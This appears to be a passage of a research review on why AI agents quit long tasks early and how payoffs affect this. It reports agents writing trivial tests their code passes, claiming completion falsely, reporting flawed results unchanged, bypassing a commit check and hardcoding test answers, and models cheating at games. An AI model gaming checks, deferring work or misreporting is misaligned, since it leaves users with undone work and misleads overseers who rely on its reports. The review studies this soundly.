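Whether an agent stops to ask "should I continue?" depends partly on what the harness tells the model. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco quotes a paragraph from Claude Code's standing instructions telling the model that the user is not watching and can't answer questions, so it should go ahead with any reversible step that follows from the request. Milco objects that the user often is available. The instruction suggests that Anthropic thought needless questions were common enough to need an instruction against them, and that it accepted some unwanted actions in exchange. A count of permission requests therefore partly measures the instructions in force at the time.

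*My AI kept pushing me to ship so I asked it why*, an essay published by O'Reilly, describes a less obvious way of leaving work undone. The model kept assigning work to a later software release that the author had never planned. When challenged, it replied that it had been inventing the release to defer work. Within a day it had put off 11 of 15 problems found in a code review.

The 11 deferrals did happen, but the model's explanation is weak evidence of why. The author's question had already suggested that the deferrals were an excuse, and models often agree with such suggestions. Software teams also routinely put off minor problems, so a model trained on their records could easily have learned the habit without any reward for saving effort.

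### Stopping at a guessed test

Fu has a more specific explanation for why the coding agents described earlier stopped after passing a few easy tests of their own. In their written reasoning, those agents discussed which tests the evaluation would probably run. Fu saw the same thing in office tasks, where an agent guessed roughly what the user expected and, after very few steps, handed over work that barely met those expectations.

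Such a test can require very little. In an example Fu takes from Google DeepMind, an agent is told to write a test first and then a program that passes it. The agent writes a test that checks only whether an empty list produces an empty list, and then a program that always returns an empty list. The program passes the test but is useless for every other input.

Fu connects this with what OpenAI and Apollo Research call reward seeking, a model's tendency to form a view of its grader and act on what it believes the grader rewards. If reward seeking is the cause, agents should stop early mainly when they suspect a shallow test. Fu cites OpenAI's estimate that GPT-5 believed it might be under evaluation in about 10% of representative customer conversations, and GPT-5.1 in about 4%. Conscious guessing about a grader may therefore explain only a small part of early stopping in real use. Agents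 could still stop early without suspecting a test because, as Fu points out, a model can apply a rule learned in training without reasoning about the grader.

Fu gives no counts, and the observations come from training and evaluation, not from customers' work, so the claim that the problem tends to get worse in larger and more capable models is one practitioner's impression. Fu also says simply forcing the agent to continue helps a lot, which suggests many of these agents could have done more.

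### Early stopping and error in long tasks

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which made reasoning models look as if they gave up on hard problems. The paper tested models on puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. As the puzzles got harder, the models reasoned at greater length, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to reason less, even though they had tokens left.

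Alex Lawsen replied that the test itself caused much of the collapse. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take at least 32,767, and writing them all out could exceed the models' output limits. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would generate the moves, models did well on puzzles they had supposedly failed. His reply explains the failures on the largest puzzles better than the shorter reasoning. The models are also well out of date now, and writing out moves is very different from working with tools for an hour.

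A long task can also fail without the agent giving up. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and any mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of decline with HORIZON, a set of tasks that can be lengthened in stages. They collected more than 3,100 runs on tasks involving web browsing, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. As the tasks grew longer, the success rate held up at first and then dropped sharply.

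HORIZON sorts failures into seven categories and includes early stopping in the definitions of some of them, rather than treating it as a separate category. For example, stopping too soon on a web task can count as a planning error. This is reasonable because Wang and colleagues were classifying causes, but their figures therefore don't measure how often agents quit. If an agent forgets a requirement and then announces that it has finished, the run is both a memory failure and an abandoned task. The main experiments also used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are now old models.

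*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a faulty data pipeline. Most tasks had a 90-minute limit. It gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted a task as solved at 0.95. Of the 660 unsolved runs, 518 (79%) ran out of time, 124 (19%) ended because the agent stopped, and the rest ended because of faults in the harness.

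Those totals omit 72 unsolved runs. Seventeen models and 46 tasks make 782 runs, of which 50 succeeded, leaving 732 unsolved. Even if all 72 missing runs were early stops, the share would rise only to 27%. In BABA-Bench, by contrast, agents chose to stop in 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs, or 71%. With rates this far apart, no single one is a good estimate for agents in general. A time limit also hides some quitting, since an agent still working after 90 minutes might have given up after 100.

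The partial marks show how much work the agents left undone. Kimi K2.6 had earned an average of only 0.11 when it stopped by choice, while Kimi K2.7 Code had earned 0.51. Li and colleagues call 14 runs that stopped with at least 0.75 "false finishes". Seven of these were on the same legal task, where seven different models stopped with between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Since their marks were so close, the most likely explanation is that they all overlooked the same requirement. A larger reward for finishing would not help an agent that believes it has finished. Kimi K2.6's runs, which averaged 0.11, are much more likely to be cases of giving up, although the agent may also have misjudged how much work was left.

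In October the same team published *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models, eight of them new, on 77 tasks with a three-hour limit. This time the harness checked each claim of completion and sent the agent back to work if the claim was wrong. The fastest models often claimed to be done long before they were. GPT-6 Astra nevertheless did best, solving 37 tasks.

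Across all the models, 42% of the successes came after the first hour, so continuing was often worthwhile, though how much so depended heavily on the model. GPT-6 Astra solved 34 of its 36 tasks within the first hour (the count by time differs slightly from the final count), whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro took a median of 141 minutes per solved task. Ending every run after an hour would have eliminated almost none of GPT-6 Astra's successes but most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. In ordinary use, however, an agent usually has nobody to tell it that its claim of completion is wrong.

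### Agents that find a fault and stop anyway

Agents sometimes stop early even after identifying the remaining problem themselves, so overlooked requirements can't explain every early stop. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* examined 800 attempts at scientific research by eight combinations of model and harness. In 660 of them (82.5%), the agent found a critical flaw while reviewing its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. In one case, the flaw was a broken baseline that a one-line change would have fixed.

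These runs fit the definition of abandonment, since the agent knew of a problem and could have kept working. But the study has a separate category for "stopping early", which together with two other patterns makes up only about 3% of recorded faults. Abandonment therefore looks rare or very common in this study depending on which label one counts. A model assigned the labels, which agreed well overall with those of human experts, but the researchers have less confidence in labels that depend on judging an agent's thinking, including this one.

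In another run from the study, the agent appears to have dropped hard work for easy work. Its overall score was the average of its scores on six problems. Its worst score was −12.1, and it noted that this problem mattered most. After one more attempt at that problem, it returned to one it had already done well on and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. Improving the worst score by about 3% would have raised the average just as much.

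The scoring rule rewarded this choice only if the agent had almost no chance of improving its result on the hard problem. The agent wrote that the data limited how far it could get, so it may have been responding to falling odds. If it was wrong about that limit, giving up on the hard problem lowered its expected score. The log fits both explanations, so experiments that vary the payoff are needed to tell them apart.

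### Agents that work too long

Coding agents also make the opposite mistake. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured when an agent's code first became correct and found that agents tend to solve a problem early and then keep working. Later edits can undo a correct repair.

In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), training an agent when to stop cut its costs by 27.6% on 178 tasks, and the share of tasks it solved rose by 2.5 percentage points. An agent trained to stop at random points had a success rate 63.5 points lower than the first agent's. With a different harness, training cut costs by 51.2% but lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. Much of what agents do after solving a problem is therefore unnecessary, but a rule that makes them stop earlier can easily cut useful work too.

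*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compared eight models on tasks with a permanent obstacle. Some models ended the run themselves, while others often continued to the 80-step limit. An incentive to save effort could explain why agents quit too soon, but not why they keep working when more effort achieves nothing. At least some of the early stops recorded in real use are therefore probably errors in judging whether a task is done.

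## Do agents respond to the payoff or to the look of the task?

Field reports show that agents stop early, but not whether a different payoff would have kept them working. To find that out, an experimenter has to change the payoff and leave the task alone. The explanation that agents quit because quitting pays makes four claims about a model at work:

- It registers the payoff, meaning that it takes in what each outcome earns.
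- It behaves differently when the payoff changes.
- The difference goes the way expected value predicts, so the model tries more when trying is worth more.
- All of this also holds outside the laboratory.

These claims are about a model's behavior during a run, after training has ended. A model whose behavior doesn't change with the payoff in an experiment may still have learned to quit from its training rewards.

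### More errors, less work

A 2026 experiment varied the size of a repair job. The experimenters gave the coding model Qwen-3-Coder-30B a small Python project with type errors, which are places where code may use the wrong kind of value, such as text where a number belongs. The model had to add a marker file, write a script that blocks any commit (a saved change to the project) while type errors remain, and then commit its own work. The experimenters also told it to fix any errors that came up.

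The experimenters ran the task 100 times at each of three error counts, with a limit of 100 steps per run. They judged each run by the state of the project and ignored the model's own account.

| Errors at the start | Finished honestly | Committed through a workaround | Quit without committing | Quitters that had edited nothing | Median steps before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 58 | 1 (2%) | 56 |
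| 51 | 0 | 33 | 64 | 50 (78%) | 20 |
| 258 | 0 | 22 | 76 | 71 (93%) | 17 |

The other two or three runs in each row presumably ran out of steps.

With more errors, moderately more runs quit, and those that quit did far less work first. With 10 errors, nearly every run that quit had tried to repair something, but with 258 errors, 71 of the 100 runs ended without a single repair. Workarounds showed no clear trend, though the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 19 points or more.

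Some of these runs were also false completions. In one run with 258 errors, the model took 12 steps and 19 seconds to write the script, try to commit and hit the block. It then reported that the block was "exactly what we wanted", because it showed that the script worked.

The stopping condition predicts something like this table. Qwen finished 15 of 100 jobs with 10 errors and none of the larger jobs, so if only a finished job counted, a long repair had almost no expected payoff. But the instructions never mentioned a payoff, so these runs can't show whether Qwen responded to one. The amount of work also rose with the error count, at about one changed line per error, so a model that stopped whenever it saw a long list of errors would produce the same table.

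### Credit for partial repairs

The experimenters then kept the 258 errors and added a short paragraph about grading. In one version, only a commit that passed the check would earn credit, and partial fixes would earn none. In the other, the score would be the share of errors fixed, even without a commit.

In 1 of 100 runs under all-or-nothing grading, the model began a repair that the type checker confirmed, compared with 41 under partial credit and 2 without any grading paragraph. The partial-credit text therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two graded versions. No run finished the job under partial credit, but 18 ran out of steps in the middle of a repair, compared with 2 in the original version. Workarounds fell from 22 runs without a grading paragraph to 12 in each graded version, though that drop could be chance.

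The model received no reward, so the wording alone had this effect. This is the clearest evidence in this experiment that information about grading changed the model's behavior. The model's messages would have given the opposite impression, because they mentioned grading in 19 all-or-nothing runs and only 7 partial-credit runs.

The change is also in the direction expected value predicts. Under all-or-nothing grading, fixing 10 of the 258 errors earns nothing, while under partial credit it earns about 0.04 of a point. The size of the change is harder to explain. Neither version deducted points for effort, so an agent that cared only about the score would have tried under both, since even a tiny chance of finishing is better than a certain zero. Expected value can account for 1 run in 100 only if the model also had a hidden aversion to effort, perhaps a habit left by length penalties in training.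 That aversion would also have to outweigh partial credit in most of the remaining 59 runs, unless the model tried in some of them and failed to fix anything.

The figure of 41 may be a little too high. The experimenters describe one partial-credit run that ended with 1 error of 258 left and a score of 0.996. That last error was a syntax error, so Python could no longer read the file. A type checker typically stops at a syntax error, so the other errors may still have been there but gone unreported. The model wrote that type errors remained throughout the code. If the experimenters used this error count to confirm repairs, some of the 41 runs may have broken a file instead of fixing it. This is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1 and 41, but checking the edited files would show how many of the repairs were real.

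### What else the grading text told the model

Besides changing the payoff, the partial-credit paragraph told the model that partial fixes were welcome and that its job was to fix type errors. Under all-or-nothing grading, one run made no repairs and concluded that the existing errors were not part of the requirements. The instructions did say to fix them, but the mistake is understandable because the errors existed before the run began and the request started with a marker file and a script. Defining the score as the share of errors fixed rules out this mistake. The model may therefore have started work because it understood the request better, not because the scoring changed.

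Separating the effects of the payoff and the request would take four versions of the paragraph, varying independently whether the team can use partial fixes and whether partial fixes earn points. The most informative version would say that the team will throw partial fixes away but that they still count towards the score. The payoff would be the better explanation if the model repaired errors mainly when repairs earned points, even if nobody wanted the work. The request would be the better explanation if the model repaired errors mainly when the team could use the result, with or without points. With 100 runs per version, an effect close to 40 points would be obvious.

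A second control would keep the paragraph's wording but vary the reward for fixing every error without committing, offering a full score, half a score or a twentieth. If effort rose steadily with the reward, it would be hard to attribute that to a better understanding of the instructions, because the request is the same in every version.

### Changing the amount

An experiment with DeepSeek v4 Pro comes close to this second control. The model had to write a function that recognises prime numbers and then run a script to submit it. One of the six tests wrongly required that 7 is not prime, so an honest function could pass only five. To pass all six, the model had to use a workaround, hardcoding the expected answers. The model could read in the script how its reward would be calculated. In one version the reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, and in the other it was the share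 of tests passed.

DeepSeek v4 Pro hardcoded the answers far less often when partial success counted, whether or not the instructions forbade hardcoding. The scoring rule changed in the script while the instructions stayed the same, so this is better evidence of a response to the payoff than the grading paragraph is. Expected value also predicts less hardcoding with partial credit, because hardcoding adds only a sixth of a point to the reward when an honest function already earns five sixths, compared with a full point under the all-or-nothing rule.

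However, the model did not respond to the amount of credit as expected value predicts. Hardcoding gains more as the honest function's share falls, so it should become more common, but it was somewhat less common when there was less credit. The experimenters suspect, with low confidence, that the model took the incorrect test for a trap when there were few tests. The model apparently responded only to whether an honest answer earned any credit.

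Partial credit reduced workarounds here but left them at 12 in 100 in the type-error experiment. A likely reason is that the honest function here was already written and needed no more work to earn five sixths of the credit. In the type-error experiment, Qwen would have had to fix hundreds of errors to earn a similar share.

The best evidence that agents respond to the size of the payoff comes from games. Gerson and Aditya studied why models cheat when they can't win fairly. Their agents played noughts and crosses against a very strong program on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins. A win earned 10 points, and a draw or loss lost 1. The agent could buy a hint showing the best next move. Gerson and Aditya varied the hint's price, with 20 runs at each price.

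As the point penalty for the hint rose, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro used it less and cheated more. Their hint use fell roughly linearly, and the same pattern appeared in chess. When the penalty reached 11 points, the three models almost never used the hint, since winning with one hint would then score −1, the same as losing. Three weaker models, o3-mini and two versions of GPT-OSS, often used it even then. Whether a model responds to payoffs therefore seems to depend on its capability, so results from a small model like Qwen may apply less well to stronger ones.

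An agent that pursued only points would never buy a hint that deducted any, because cheating earns the full 10 points. Even the smooth decline in hint buying as the deduction grows therefore needs another explanation. Gerson and Aditya raise this puzzle and suggest that something else, such as a bias against cheating, discourages the models from cheating. If that bias were worth a fixed 5 points, the models would buy hints that deducted fewer than 5 points and cheat when hints deducted more. A gradual decline requires the bias to vary from run to run, or the agents to differ in how many hints they expect to need, because each extra hint deducts more points.

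The measure compares runs that bought a hint with runs that cheated and leaves out those that did neither, so it can't show how often an agent played on and lost. With at most 20 runs per price, a measured share of 50% could reflect a true share from about 30% to 70%, so the trend across many prices is more reliable than the share at any one price.

### Promised money

Economists often use short, tedious tasks to test whether people work harder for money. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight such tasks, including adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. One version of the prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and another said there would be no payment.

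The models got 68.6% of answers right with the promise and 68.1% without it. Each figure rests on 3,680 answers, so a true effect of more than about 3 points would very probably have shown up. Belotti and colleagues also checked whether opposite effects in different models had cancelled out, but found only small differences with no consistent pattern. Telling the models to act as human participants made no difference either.

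The result is convincing for accuracy on short tasks, but it is weak evidence about giving up, because each task called for a single answer and there was no long job to abandon. Most of the models already got nearly every addition right, and other tasks mainly tested how well a model reads a picture. Answers also counted as wrong if they exceeded 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, so extra effort could have lowered the score.

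*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested stronger wording on tasks closer to office work, such as finding a meeting time in several calendars. Half of the 240 runs used a neutral prompt, and the other half used one that told the model its bonus and continued employment depended on success. With an ordinary budget, the model succeeded in 90% of tasks with the neutral prompt and 87% with the stronger one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62).

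The comparison included 240 runs, but wording could matter on only 15 scheduling tasks, because the other three kinds of task were so easy that the model almost never failed. The model solved nine of the 15 with the neutral prompt and eight with the other. Even a fairly large benefit could go unnoticed in so few tasks.

More resources did help. Su sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger reasoning budget and gave every task a check and a second attempt. Success on the scheduling tasks rose from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the overall cost per task. Token use rose by only about a third, so most of the extra cost came from the stronger model, which Su assumed to be four times as expensive per token. Since the model, the budget, the check and the retry all changed together, it isn't clear which helped. In the stopping condition, these changes raised the chance of success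 but did not change the reward.

Su argues that words are an incentive only if they change what the agent can do or what it receives. By that standard, neither of these experiments offered the models an incentive, which would explain why they found no effect. But the partial-credit paragraph didn't offer one either, because nobody delivered the credit, and it still changed what Qwen did in about 40 of 100 runs.

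This might be because the grading paragraph told the model which work counted, whereas a promise of money doesn't change the task. It might also be because much of a model's training uses scored tasks, and probably none of it uses paid ones. So finding that money has no effect doesn't imply that grades have none.

### Reported motivation and actual effort

A model can take a payoff into account without working harder for it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of more than 1,300 tasks. These ratings are outputs and need not reflect any inner state. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the ratings. It also made the models more likely to pick the rewarded task when they had to choose between two.

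Once the models were doing the task, the same promise led some of them, but not others, to put in more effort, as judged by another language model. The threat of losing money usually had a stronger effect than the chance of gaining it. So the payoff influenced which tasks these models chose, but it didn't reliably make them work harder. The five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are long out of date, and the hint-price results suggest that stronger models could respond differently.

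Discouragement worked much more reliably. When the prompt called the task meaningless or futile, all five models wrote less and did worse. This looks like a response to a low payoff, since effort that can't succeed is worth nothing, but the futility prompt also included the phrase "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try. A better prompt would state only that earlier attempts had failed and leave the conclusion to the model.

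The look of a task mattered even when nobody mentioned a payoff. A task's category accounted for 68% of the variation in the models' ratings. Coding tasks scored high, and repetitive ones, such as counting to a billion, scored low. The models also tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. It is therefore plausible that models avoid long, dull tasks regardless of the payoff, although choosing between two tasks is different from quitting one halfway.

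### Experience counts for more than description

These experiments described the payoff or the difficulty in words, and a description may be a weak substitute for experience. In the noughts-and-crosses experiment, the agents played a practice game before the official one. After losing the practice game, o3 and GPT-5 bought more hints and cheated more often than after winning it. This fits with agents responding to expected value, because an agent with little chance of winning fairly gains more from any alternative.

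Gerson and Aditya then left out the practice game and only told the models how it had gone. The effect mostly disappeared for o3 and was weaker for GPT-5. They advise against assuming that describing an event in the prompt has the same effect as the event itself. Experiments that only promise money could therefore underestimate how strongly models respond to a payoff they have encountered during a run, for instance through repeated failures or rejected work.

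### Holding on too long

In a fishing game where models had to learn the payoff from experience, most held on to a goal for too long. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) adapted the game from research on people. In each of 300 rounds, the player receives offers of crab, octopus and fish and accepts one. A full net earns a point, but it can hold only one kind of animal, so switching to another empties it.

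Suppose a net holds 20 of the 33 crabs it needs, and crab offers have fallen to 1 per round while fish offers are 6 per round. Filling the crab net will take 13 more rounds, but filling a new net with fish will take only six, so the player should give up the crabs. The offers change gradually, with occasional jumps, so a good player has to keep comparing them.

Molinaro and colleagues measured how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. The ideal value is 0, and a positive value means the player gives up too late. The average was 3.2 for people, 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.7 for Qwen3 32B and 4.6 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30, which was too few times to calculate its value. Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, gave up too early, at −1.7, and filled about 20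 nets, compared with 39 for people.

The payoff was explicit here, yet four of the five models stuck with a goal after it stopped being worthwhile. This is the opposite of the mistake Qwen seemed to make with 258 errors, and it counts against the idea that models generally follow expected value. It is weaker evidence about effort, because persisting was also the easier choice. Staying with crab meant repeating the previous answer, while a good switch required comparing the offers again. GPT-5 also ran with its reasoning set to the minimum. In real work, carrying on usually takes more effort than stopping, although some models keep working even after a message tells them to stop.

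The main experiment in the same study looks more like abandoning hard tasks. The models chose which of six potions to brew and discovered the recipes by trial and error. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose two-ingredient potions more often than people did and avoided four-ingredient ones. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B also kept repeating a recipe they had already solved. They succeeded more often than people when they could choose which potion to brew, but did worse in a surprise test on all the potions.

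The models received no explicit reward for a successful potion, so they may have preferred short recipes simply because they were short. But if a filled flask counts as a reward, the preference makes sense, because a random guess is right one time in 12 for a two-ingredient potion and one time in 24 for the others. We can't distinguish between these explanations from this experiment, but we could by repeating it with a larger reward for the harder potions.

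### Explanations that need no payoff

The experimenters who ran the type-error task think the model reacted to the number of errors without estimating the work. Qwen ran the type checker and received every error in detail, but it never wrote down how long the repairs might take. Its behaviour changed abruptly between 10 and 51 errors, then only a little when the count rose fivefold from there. This pattern fits a reflex, which Qwen could plausibly have learned from records of programmers' work, since programmers often leave a long list of old errors for later.

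Still, the error count stayed at 258 when partial credit raised the number of runs with confirmed repairs from 1 to 41, so the reflex can't be a fixed one. The missing estimate is also weak evidence, since Qwen-3-Coder-30B doesn't write out its reasoning and might have considered the amount of work without saying so. A better test would vary the error count and the amount of work separately. One project could have 258 errors that all disappear after a single edit, and another 51 that each need their own repair. A model that reacts to the error count should give up more often on the first project, and one that responds to the work should do so on the second.

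Lack of ability explains the results at the larger error counts without reference to motives. Even with 10 errors, Qwen finished honestly in only 15 of 100 runs, although the quitters typically worked for 56 steps. Repairing 258 errors would not normally fit within 100 steps. Su's results also fit this explanation, because resources helped where encouragement did not. So do the results of Vasudevan and colleagues, whose agents finished far more often once they had a route known to work. If ability is the main problem, a larger reward will mostly make agents work longer before they fail.

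Ability limits what an agent can finish, but it doesn't determine whether the agent starts. The same model, with the same ability and the same errors, started work 40 times more often when the text changed. Ability can also affect the incentive to try. Under all-or-nothing grading, low ability makes an attempt worth little, so a weak model that quits may be doing what the scheme rewards.

The idea that models do what they think the request calls for explains more of the results than either of these. On this view, a payoff matters only as a clue to what is wanted. Models take partial credit as a sign that incomplete work is wanted, and "No point in trying hard" as an instruction not to try. A promise of money changes nothing because it contains no information about the task. A script that gives five sixths of the reward for an honest function suggests that an honest function is acceptable,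 which would explain why the exact amount made no difference to DeepSeek v4 Pro.

The effect of hint penalties is the hardest result to explain this way, because only a number changed and the models' behaviour changed smoothly with it. But the models in that experiment had instructions to set a record by getting the highest score they could. Following those instructions meant taking the penalties into account, so the experiment can't distinguish responding to the payoff from obeying the request. To separate the two, the prompt would have to mention the points without an instruction to score highly.

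This explanation is incomplete, because the original instructions already told Qwen to fix any errors, and in most runs with 258 errors it did not. A tendency to follow instructions can't account for that unless the model also tends to misread them when the work is long, and we would then need to explain why long work has that effect. The most likely explanation is that the job was beyond the model, the request could be read as asking for a smaller job, and nothing in the original text made a partial repair seem worthwhile. The evidence that agents respond to the payoff is good for strong models explicitly told to maximise a score, and much weaker for agents that are just given a job to do.

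### From stated scores to ordinary work

Outside the laboratory, an agent is usually not given a score. To respond to a payoff, it would have to guess that someone will grade its work and how, and the estimates Fu cites suggest that models rarely do this in real conversations. Early stopping in ordinary use is therefore more likely to come from habits learned in training than from a calculation about the task.

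Board games, fishing nets and a test that treats 7 as not prime also look artificial, and models may behave differently when they recognise an experiment. The type-error task is the most realistic, since real projects often contain old, unfixed errors. But that experiment tested one model, which writes no reasoning, on one small project and stopped every run at 100 steps. A stronger model might fix all 258 errors, in which case studying why it quits would require a much larger job.

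An operator could test the claim on real work with little effort. The operator would add one of three sentences, chosen at random, to each of a few hundred long jobs: a statement that a partial result is useful, a statement that the agent's score depends on the share completed, or a neutral remark of the same length. The operator would then count the jobs that the agent ended before finishing and measure how much of each it had completed. If saying that partial results are useful worked as well as offering a score, the operator would not need to mention a score.

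## Changing the payoff: partial credit, retry subsidies and cost shaping

A principal can change what the operator earns, and a developer can change the reward a model trains on. Researchers have tried partial credit, extra resources and milder training penalties on language models. The case for the other remedies rests on arithmetic, economic theory and experiments with people.

### Refunding part of each attempt

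In the $12 example, the operator made two attempts at a task, although nine would have been best for the operator and the principal together. It received 30% of the finished task's $40 value but paid the whole $1 cost of each attempt. If the principal refunds $0.70 per attempt, the operator also bears 30% of the cost. Its break-even belief then falls from 0.417 to 0.30/(0.2 × 12), or 0.125, the same as the principal's, so it makes nine attempts.

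The same reasoning works for other tasks. Let V be the value of the finished task and a the operator's share of both the value and the cost. The operator gains from another attempt if

q × aV > a × c

The a cancels, leaving q × V > c, the condition for the two parties together. This is the equal-shares rule. To apply it, the principal must know the task's value and the cost of an attempt, but not the odds of success. The rule also assumes that the operator gives up nothing by continuing. If the operator could earn 10 cents elsewhere instead of making another attempt, it would weigh the full 10 cents against 30% of the gain and stop after eight attempts.

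The table compares the refund with a larger bonus, using averages per task.

| Payment | Attempts allowed | Tasks finished | Operator's gain | Principal's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 bonus | 2 | 18% | $0.26 | $5.04 | $5.30 |
| $17.25 bonus | 5 | 34% | $1.62 | $7.65 | $9.27 |
| $35 bonus | 9 | 43% | $8.49 | $2.16 | $10.65 |
| $12 bonus, $0.70 refund | 9 | 43% | $3.20 | $7.46 | $10.65 |
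| $8 bonus, $0.80 refund | 9 | 43% | $2.13 | $8.52 | $10.65 |

Without a refund, the bonus has to be about $35 to get the operator to make nine attempts, because the ninth has only a 2.9% chance of success. The principal would pay the same $35 even if the first attempt succeeded, and would end up worse off than if the operator had quit after two. The principal's best bonus without a refund is about $17.25, which produces five attempts. Both parties do better with an $8 bonus and an 80-cent refund.

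If the principal can't verify attempts, the refund lets the operator profit from fake ones. A sham attempt that costs nothing earns $0.70, so nine of them earn $6.30, about twice the average profit from honest work. The principal can remove most of this problem by refunding only computing that the operator can prove it bought, since a real but pointless attempt still loses the operator $0.30. But an operator that sells its own computing can still profit from pointless attempts if an attempt billed at $1 really costs it less than $0.70.

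A refund can also be too large. At $0.90 per attempt with a $12 bonus, the operator would make 15 attempts, six more than are worthwhile. Even the correct refund will look wasteful afterwards, because about two-thirds of all attempts go to impossible tasks. A principal who cut the refund for that reason would leave some solvable tasks unsolved, because nobody can tell in advance which tasks are solvable.

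Another way to keep the operator trying is to raise the bonus after each failure, from $10 for success on the first attempt to about $35 on the ninth. But an operator that succeeded at once could hide the result, report eight failures and collect $25 more. Pay that rises with consecutive completed tasks avoids this problem because it rewards finished work. *The motivating power of streaks* (Mehr, Silverman and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with people that such pay increased persistence more than larger flat payments did, and attributed the effect to a stronger commitment to maximising earnings. An operator that already maximises its earnings would probably respond less.

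Nobody seems to have tested a retry subsidy on operators of language-model agents. Su's experiment comes closest, but Su supplied the second attempt directly. The result shows that more resources can help, but not whether an operator would buy them if someone else paid most of the cost.

### Paying for each part

Partial credit can give an agent a reason to start a task but not to finish it. Suppose a task has ten parts that pay $1 each. The first nine cost $0.50 each in computing, and the last costs $4. The operator makes $4.50 on the first nine and would lose $3 on the last, so the agent stops after nine. The last part becomes worth doing only if the principal adds a completion bonus of more than $3.

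In this case, all-or-nothing pay would have worked better. The whole task costs $8.50, so an operator that received $10 only on completion would finish it and make $1.50. The principal can also keep partial credit without spending more, for instance by paying $0.60 per part and $4 on completion, so that the last part brings in $4.60. However, the principal needs a fair idea of the costs, because with $0.70 per part and a $3 bonus, which also add up to $10, the operator would leave the last part undone.

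All-or-nothing pay does worse when success is uncertain. If the expensive part works only 80% of the time and has to come last, the task brings in $8 on average and costs $8.50, so the operator won't start. If the agent can attempt that part first, the operator makes 40 cents on average, because it spends the other $4.50 only if that part has worked. The operator therefore has reason to start with the riskiest part under all-or-nothing pay, but to leave it until last or skip it when every part pays the same.

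The type-error experiment fits this pattern, since partial credit got many more runs to start repairs but none to finish the job. The experimenters did not combine partial credit with a bonus for a commit that passed the check. That combination would be more useful to a principal who needs the whole job done, provided the job was small enough for the model to finish.

Experiments with people suggest that the best scheme depends on who is doing the work. In *Incentives to Persevere*, Incekara-Hafalir, Lee and colleagues studied 343 students in Malaysia whose weekly quizzes were worth 10 marks in total. Some students earned marks for each quiz, and 69% of them completed every quiz. Others earned all 10 marks if they completed every quiz and none otherwise, and 74% of them completed every quiz, though the difference could be due to chance. A third group could choose between the two schemes.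 About half chose all-or-nothing, and 80% of the whole group completed every quiz.

Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues offer the explanation that all-or-nothing rewards encourage some people and discourage others. Suppose there are two quizzes worth 1 point each. A quiz takes effort worth 0.2 points in a good week and 0.8 in a bad one, and three weeks in four are good. If each quiz earns only its own mark, a student who values future marks at 60% of their worth will skip a quiz in a bad week, so she completes both 56% of the time. If she must complete both quizzes to earn either mark, she always completes them, because finishing the second quiz now earns her two marks.

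Another student counts future marks at 22% of their value. With separate marks, he also completes both quizzes 56% of the time. Under all-or-nothing marking, he would give up in a bad second week, and this risk makes the first quiz not worth doing even in a good week, so he does neither quiz. He is discouraged because one reward depends on both quizzes, which could also discourage an operator with no bias towards the present.

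Full completion was also higher in two later trials when students could choose between all-or-nothing marks and marks per quiz. In 2017, it was 50% among students with a choice and 20% among those assigned marks per quiz. In 2018, the figures were 60% and 47%, a difference that could have been chance. Only 26% of students given the choice picked all-or-nothing in 2017, and 15% in 2018. Even those who picked marks per quiz in 2017 did much better than students who had no choice, so having a choice may itself have motivated people. That effect is less likely when a firm sets an agent's budget.

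The other advantage of choice could carry over too, because an operator usually knows more than the principal about what its agent can do, and its choice of contract would reveal some of that knowledge. In the model by Halac and colleagues, the principal likewise can't observe the agent's ability or what the agent has learned about the project. If a principal offered a choice between pay per part and a larger all-or-nothing payment, operators with reliable agents would tend to choose the all-or-nothing payment.

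### Charging for failure

A charge for failure discourages operators from promising more than their agents can deliver. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a film company that values a job at 300. Three contractors have costs of 100, 150 and 200 and success rates of 50%, 90% and 100%. The second is the best choice, because on average its work is worth 120 more than it costs. But if payment doesn't depend on the result, the first contractor can claim a 100% success rate, win the job and receive 180.

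Under an earlier mechanism by Porter and colleagues, that contractor would receive 180 if it succeeded and pay 120 if it failed. Its average income would be 30, so after its costs it would lose 70 by exaggerating. The charge works without anyone having to prove that the contractor lied, because a contractor that exaggerates its success rate fails, and pays, more often than its claimed rate implies.

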